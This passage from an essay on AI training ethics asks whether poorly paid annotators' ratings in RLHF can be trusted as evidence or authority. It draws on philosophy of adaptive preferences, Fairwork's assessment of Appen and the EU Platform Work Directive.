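By this test, Ruth's choice of $3 an hour over $1.50 is not adaptive. If another vendor offered her $10 for the same work, she would presumably take it. People can also be content without having adapted in this sense. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomies, who can be happier than they expected but would still rather not have a colostomy. An annotator may likewise enjoy her job and still want a better one.

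Adaptation is a particular problem for anyone who measures well-being by asking people whether they are satisfied, because someone who has learned to want very little can be satisfied and still badly off. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a common reason for denying that well-being is just happiness. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

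In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum admits that her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted. Part of her answer is that governments should make these things possible without requiring anyone to use them. For the tenant, that would mean offering her a free lawyer and letting her decide whether to use one, rather than discounting her rating of the chatbot on the theory that she ought to want more.

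### Enoch's case for giving some preferences less weight

Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a decision if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation if the decision reflects her own deep commitments. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She makes the decision, so she has sovereignty. But Enoch argues that if she has this preference because her society violates her rights, she lacks nonalienation when she acts on it and is more like "a pawn in someone else's game" than the author of her life, even if she approves of the preference wholeheartedly.

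Enoch focuses on how she came to have the preference. Another woman could make the same sacrifice fully autonomously if she did it out of love, in a society that did not expect it. Injustice undermines autonomy only if it shapes the preference in the right way. If kidnappers lock a man in a room with a piano and he learns to love playing it, that love is still his own. Autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. A person may also make a preference shaped by injustice her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

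Suppose clinics in Ruth's city have unlawfully refused to explain diagnoses to poor patients, and she has come to prefer doctors who don't explain. When she compares a curt medical answer with a thorough one, she sincerely picks the curt one, so her rating is good evidence of what she likes. But on Enoch's account, a developer has less reason to satisfy that preference than if she had formed it under fair conditions.

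Enoch draws a cautious conclusion about interference, since he thinks there can be many other reasons to leave people alone. He is more confident that we have weaker reasons to help someone carry out a choice that injustice has produced. This second claim fits AI training better, because a developer that trains on Ruth's rating builds her preference into a product that other people will use.

Pettigrew (2024) doubts in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that preferences caused by oppression always lack autonomy. He imagines a self-reliant gay man in a homophobic society who cannot stop attacks and police intimidation on his own. The man reluctantly joins a group of activists and over time comes to prefer working together. Oppression produced this preference, yet it seems to be his own. Similarly, an annotator might join a workers' association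 after an unfair dismissal and come to value collective bargaining. It would be perverse to discount her views on organizing because an injustice led her to them. Enoch could answer that she has made the preference her own, but a developer would then have to find out whether she had.

Pettigrew also suspects that the account is circular. Whether a preference is suspect depends on whether the society that shaped it is unjust, but whether the society is unjust may depend partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are suspect. In his example, a society offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and everyone comes to like what is on offer. The circularity is a problem for subtle cases like this one, but less so for blatant injustices, which Enoch recommends relying on. We can tell that a vendor wrongly kept Ruth's pay without knowing her preferences.

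Pettigrew asks whether a group should leave out adaptive preferences when it combines its members' preferences to make a decision. He does not answer the question, but a developer that pools thousands of ratings into one reward model has to answer it.

### Aligning AI to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan avoid having to judge individual raters. They would hold every AI system to fixed minimum standards, which require it to aim to be competent and to be accurate, honest and lawful. People's preferences count only once the system meets those standards. They choose these standards because developers can check each one against something other than approval, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence.

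One of Kazeev and Phan's examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. In a large survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job this way was common. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects", and argue that an AI trained on them would entrench those institutions.

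However, people can say that a practice is common without wanting it. The better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Even that does not show what people would choose if they could get a job without connections.

The floor has the advantage of applying to everyone. Kazeev and Phan report that 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. A rule against helping with bribery doesn't depend on poor people having worse judgment. The floor also covers the tenant whose chatbot gives her the wrong filing deadline, because the date is wrong however highly she rates the answer.

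But the floor leaves many questions open, such as how much weight career advice should give family obligations. Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to people's values on these questions, so someone still has to decide how much Ruth's ratings count. They also fairly criticize RLHF for reflecting "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample", but this does not show that researchers have a better claim to decide.

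### The objection from paternalism

Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* rejects the idea that oppressed people are less autonomous. We usually defer to people's choices because we see those choices as their own, so telling policymakers that a group lacks autonomy invites them to override the group's choices.

Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts a marriage her parents propose, because girls who finish school cannot find decent jobs. She may dream of a career and still judge correctly that marriage is her best chance of economic security. Outsiders who think she cannot choose for herself have little reason to ask why she is leaving school. They may try to raise her ambitions when the problem is violence in the classroom. If they simply prevent the marriage, they may take away her only way out of extreme poverty.

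Khader draws on the philosopher Uma Narayan, who holds that women in such positions have "real stakes" and deliberate skillfully among unjustly limited options. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti had earlier described, in *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, how women work out strategies within the rules that different systems of male dominance impose. Hirji argues in *Oppressive Double Binds* that when a person contributes to her own oppression whatever she does, her agency is limited but her autonomy can remain intact. An annotator may understand her position perfectly well and still face a choice like this, if she might lose her job for reporting an unfair guideline but would help the guideline survive by keeping quiet.

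Khader leaves room for outsiders to intervene. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that she thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because they do not lead to flourishing lives. People who have them are still agents making reasonable choices within narrow limits.

In ordinary cases, Enoch agrees with Khader more than his title suggests. He thinks taking away someone's best available option, without changing what made it the best, adds "insult to injury". Neither would dismiss Ruth's preference for the $3 job. They disagree when injustice has changed the preference itself, as it did with the medical answers. But Enoch admits that outsiders will find it extremely hard to tell the two kinds of case apart, and that the inquiry needed to do so may be unacceptable.

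This difficulty is a strong argument against discounting ratings. A developer usually knows much less about an annotator than a social worker knows about a client. To discount adaptive preferences, the developer would have to guess who has them from facts like income or nationality, which in practice would mean trusting poor people less. Suppose poor people are 40 percent of a chatbot's users but supply only 20 percent of its ratings. If the developer gives each of their ratings half the normal weight, their share of the total weight falls to 11 percent.

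Vendors hire many low-paid annotators, so poor people are not scarce in some pools. But people without a computer or a reliable connection are probably missing from most pools. The developer would also lose information, because often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them, as Coyne notes. For example, a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer knows better than a well-paid engineer that advice to call one is useless to her.

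### Keeping the comparison without assuming endorsement

A developer can believe what people tell it without inferring more than they said. For example, it can train on Ruth's preference for answer A over answer B and ask her separately whether either answer was good enough. This fits Enoch's idea of contrastive consent.

This works well for the tenant. Her high rating cannot show that the chatbot is as good as a lawyer, but a developer can check by having lawyers review its answers.

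In Variant 2, Ruth may pick A only to match the reference answer and keep her job, so the developer should drop the rating or ask her again without the penalty. This does not disrespect her, because the reason to doubt the rating is the vendor's rule, not her judgment.

The medical answers are harder because the unfair clinics changed the comparison itself. If the developer keeps Ruth's rating, the rating helps teach the model to be curt. If the developer throws it out, they assume that they know better than she does. They could instead let her spend a few weeks using a chatbot that explains things, then ask again. If she still prefers curt answers, Khader's argument gives the developer good reason to believe her, and Enoch might say that she has made the preference her own. This would be too expensive for most comparisons but could be worthwhile for a few important ones.

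Even a developer who interprets a rating perfectly still has to decide what the model should do. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues that pooling people's preferences "cannot bypass deep normative commitments". Counting everyone equally is a moral decision, and so is choosing whom to ask. A developer therefore needs a reason to let these particular people decide.

### What would make ratings valid as authority

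In Coyne's account, an authority's rating counts because of who gave it. Annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by what they decide. Coyne argues that people can have authority over a company that hires and instructs them, much as an independent agency can supervise the government that set it up. A developer can choose the questions and the voting rule, then not interfere with the result.

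If annotators are checked against the developer's own answers, neither condition is met. Suppose a representative panel of 100 people considers whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question. Fifty-five want it to stay neutral and 45 want it to take sides. The developer's reference answer is that it should take sides, and the vendor removes 20 of the 55 for disagreeing. The panel now votes 45 to 35 for taking sides, but it no longer represents the population, and the developer has in effect chosen the result. Training panelists on worked examples can have a similar effect without removing anyone.

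Coyne does not discuss economic dependence, but a panelist who relies on the developer for her income may hesitate to vote against it, even if nobody has threatened her. Judges often have fixed terms and protected salaries for this reason. Panelists with few alternatives would need similar protection, such as full payment in advance and a term that the developer cannot cut short.

None of these arrangements gives authority to Ruth's ratings. In variant 1 she rates freely, but the vendor recruited her because she would work for $3 an hour, not because she represents anyone. In variant 2 she is not independent. In variant 3 the vendor keeps the earned pay of anyone who quits, which also affects who stays to rate. Making Ruth rich would not solve this on its own, because a wealthy volunteer has no more right than she does to decide how everyone's chatbot behaves.

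The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reach a broader conclusion in a 2025 article, which their research group, MINT, summarizes in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). According to the summary, they argue that morally controversial outputs do not get enough justification or political legitimacy from crowdsourcing, RLHF or constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. Justification here means good reason to think that the output is right, and legitimacy means that those who chose it were entitled to choose it.

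Their argument covers questions on which reasonable people disagree, so it does not rule out using ratings to improve a chatbot's arithmetic. For controversial questions, Coyne's conditions support their verdict on ordinary RLHF, since vendors do not recruit annotators to represent the public and developers do not promise to obey them. The same conditions suggest that a properly chosen panel could be more legitimate, but its answers might still be unjustified, because a fair vote can produce a bad decision.

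Some questions don't need a panel. Coyne thinks a company may choose its chatbot's tone by itself because it owns the product, and that questions of accuracy should be settled with evidence rather than votes. Coyne recommends giving panels authority over political controversies, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. But sharing authority spreads responsibility, which could leave nobody clearly accountable when a model does harm.

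### What each remedy repairs

Fair work, honest data and public control are separate goals, though proposals to improve annotators' position often treat them as one. Most remedies serve only one or two of the three.

| Remedy | Permission | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Makes the agreement fairer and may make it voluntary | Does not remove pressure toward the expected answer | No effect |
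| No penalty for honest disagreement | Removes a threat if the vendor had promised free judgment | Removes a reason to hide an opinion | Necessary but not enough |
| Leaving with all earned pay | Removes the threat in variant 3 | Small effect | Small effect |
| Appeals against lost work or bad scores | Gives workers a way to enforce the terms | Helps if they can win and do not fear using it | Small effect |
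| A union | Lets workers negotiate terms together | Can win protection for disagreement | Speaks for annotators, not the public |
| A representative public panel | Panelists still need fair terms | Good evidence of the public's views | Can provide it if the developer agrees to be bound |

#### Appen's reforms

Outside pressure can lead a company to make changes, as it did at the data vendor Appen. Fairwork assessed Appen's site at Imus in the Philippines between September 2024 and October 2025. The site employed about 1,400 data workers, of whom 129 completed a survey and 14 gave interviews. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment and received a final score of 4 out of 10.

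Several of these changes gave workers more say. They can now contest the quality audits that affect their performance scores, and Appen has written this process into its code of conduct. They have five working days to appeal a dismissal. They can raise concerns with managers through a forum with elected leaders, which meets every month during paid time. Appen also stopped using Time Doctor, a program that could monitor workers' screens.

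The right to contest an audit matters most for the ratings. When an auditor marks an annotator wrong, the annotator can now argue that the reference answer is wrong. But Fairwork assessed working conditions, not data, so we don't know whether annotators now disagree more often. One long-serving annotator said, "There's a fear of speaking up", and reported seeing people lose their jobs after complaining. An appeals process will not improve ratings much if people are afraid to use it.

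None of the 15 changes raised basic pay or gave anyone a permanent contract. Workers earned about $278 a month, which is above the legal minimum, but 57 percent of those surveyed always or most of the time worried about covering their living costs. When a client has no work, Appen can still put people on unpaid leave. Managers say this usually lasts no more than a week, but one worker said hers had sometimes lasted months. An annotator who wins her appeal can therefore still lose her income when a client leaves. The assessment covered only employees at one site, so it does not show whether Appen's many remote freelancers gained any of these rights.

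#### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, will give some annotators rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Member states must put it into national law by December 2, 2026. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If an automated system contributed to such a decision, the worker can ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks.

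These rights mainly strengthen permission, because they make it harder for a platform to hold people to terms that exist only on paper. They do little to strengthen evidence unless workers also use them to challenge reference answers, since a human manager can still drop someone for disagreeing too often. They also apply only to work done in the EU, so they would not have helped Alejandra, the annotator in Peru who still had no explanation four months after losing her account. The deadline is too recent for anyone to have measured the directive's effects.

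#### Letting the public write the principles

In collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes the principles that a model uses to judge answers. Anthropic tried this with about 1,000 Americans, who proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

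These results are evidence against the common worry that public input would make a model worse. They do not show that the participants had authority, which depends on how the organizers chose them and whether the company had agreed to follow principles it disliked. The participants were also Americans, who cannot represent users in Kenya or the Philippines.

A panel that included people with few alternatives would have to pay them enough to take part, and pay them the same however they voted. Their votes would also reflect any adaptive preferences they have. But panelists can explain their reasons and hear about options they have never had, which annotators who only click on A or B cannot do. If Ruth won a seat by lottery, she could help decide whether chatbots should take sides in politics, and the developer would have to accept the panel's vote. But the vendor could still drop her from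 her $3 job for giving the same opinion there.
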